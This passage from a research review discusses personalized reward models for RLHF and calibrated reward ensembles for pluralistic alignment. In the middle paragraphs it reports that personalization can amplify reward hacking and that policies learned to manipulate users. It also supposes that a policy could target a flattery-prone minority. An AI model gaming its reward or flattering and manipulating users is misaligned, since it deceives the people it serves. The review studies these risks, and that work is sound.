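Variational preference learning served the minority no better than the pooled model. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) offers a possible explanation. When data is sparse and the reward model is powerful, training can lead the model to ignore z, the description of the user, and become an ordinary single-reward model again. Kim and Kim add imaginary users whose choices are exactly the opposite of real users' choices, which pushes the network to give opposite tastes different descriptions.

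PAFO starts with a reward model trained on everyone's data, then makes a copy for each minority and trains it further on that minority's data. A final model learns to reproduce the reward differences of the specialist copy that matches each training example. The final model needs group labels only during training, since it later relies on the user's identity and earlier choices. The specialists' high accuracy suggests there was enough minority data to learn from. Most of the remaining difficulty seems to be fitting everyone's tastes into one model.

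None of these three projects optimised a language model against its personalised rewards, so their language results concern accuracy and fairness, not hacking. Poddar and colleagues did train policies for simulated robots and measured whether the robots completed each user's real task, such as putting a bowl where that user wanted it. The robots succeeded more often with personalised rewards than with pooled ones, but the researchers did not increase the optimisation to see when performance would fall.

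Personalisation corrects a pooled target that was wrong for some users, but it bases each user's reward on fewer judgements. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that this can amplify reward hacking, and suggests combining personal rewards with a shared safety model. Personalisation also gives the policy more information about who will judge it, and Williams and colleagues' policies learned to manipulate users when they had such information. In the example above, three survey answers raise the probability that someone belongs to the minority from 2% to 57%. If that minority is easy to flatter, the policy then has nearly all the information it needs to target them with flattery.

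### Reward functions that vote like the public

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses several reward functions that are meant to disagree as often as people do, without identifying who holds which views. If 60% of raters prefer one answer to another, reward functions with 60% of the total weight should prefer it too. The calibration error is the squared difference between these two shares, averaged over pairs of answers. A single reward function that sides with the majority has an error of 0.16 on this pair.

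In principle, a small collection of reward functions is enough. If developers could copy the reward functions of k randomly chosen raters, the expected error would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 functions would keep it to 0.01 or less. In practice, developers can't observe raters' reward functions, and finding a perfectly calibrated collection is computationally intractable in general. Halpern and colleagues therefore add one reward model at a time, training each new one on the difference between the real vote shares and those predicted so far. On four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two to four reward models had a lower error than is possible with any single function that always picks a winner.

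The reward functions don't have to correspond to real groups. Suppose raters split evenly between joking and serious answers, and also between long and short ones. One function that favours long, joking answers and another that favours short, serious ones would fit these votes. A function for short, joking answers and another for long, serious ones would fit them equally well. If the votes are anonymous and each covers only one feature, there is no way to tell which pair describes the real raters, and a policy trained on the wrong pair might please nobody.

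How much the method helps a minority depends on how developers use the resulting policies. In the grant example, calibrated rewards would put 80% of the weight on not mentioning the grant and 20% on mentioning it. If the system picks a policy at random for each question, the average utility is 0.24, the same as with pooled training at β = 1. If students choose the policy they prefer, the average is 2.0, because only low-income students hear about the grant. The researchers also suggest showing users several answers or combining them into one.

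Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove extreme reward functions without losing much calibration. They measure extremeness by how often a function disagrees with randomly chosen raters. Removing extreme functions could exclude one that represents raters who reward flattery, so that no policy is trained on it. But the measure doesn't distinguish harmful tastes from unusual needs. On the grant question, the function that favours telling disagrees with 80% of raters, while the function that favours silence disagrees with 20%, so a strict enough limit would remove the function that favours telling.

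The experiments measured calibration and whether the reward models ranked answers differently. The researchers used the reward models to rank 100 answers per prompt, but they didn't train policies on the models or check the top-ranked answers against new human votes. Each policy would still be trained on a reward model with its own errors. The later models may have larger errors because they learn from what the earlier ones left unexplained. In MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which have an average of four or fewer votes per pair, much of this unexplained part is sampling noise.
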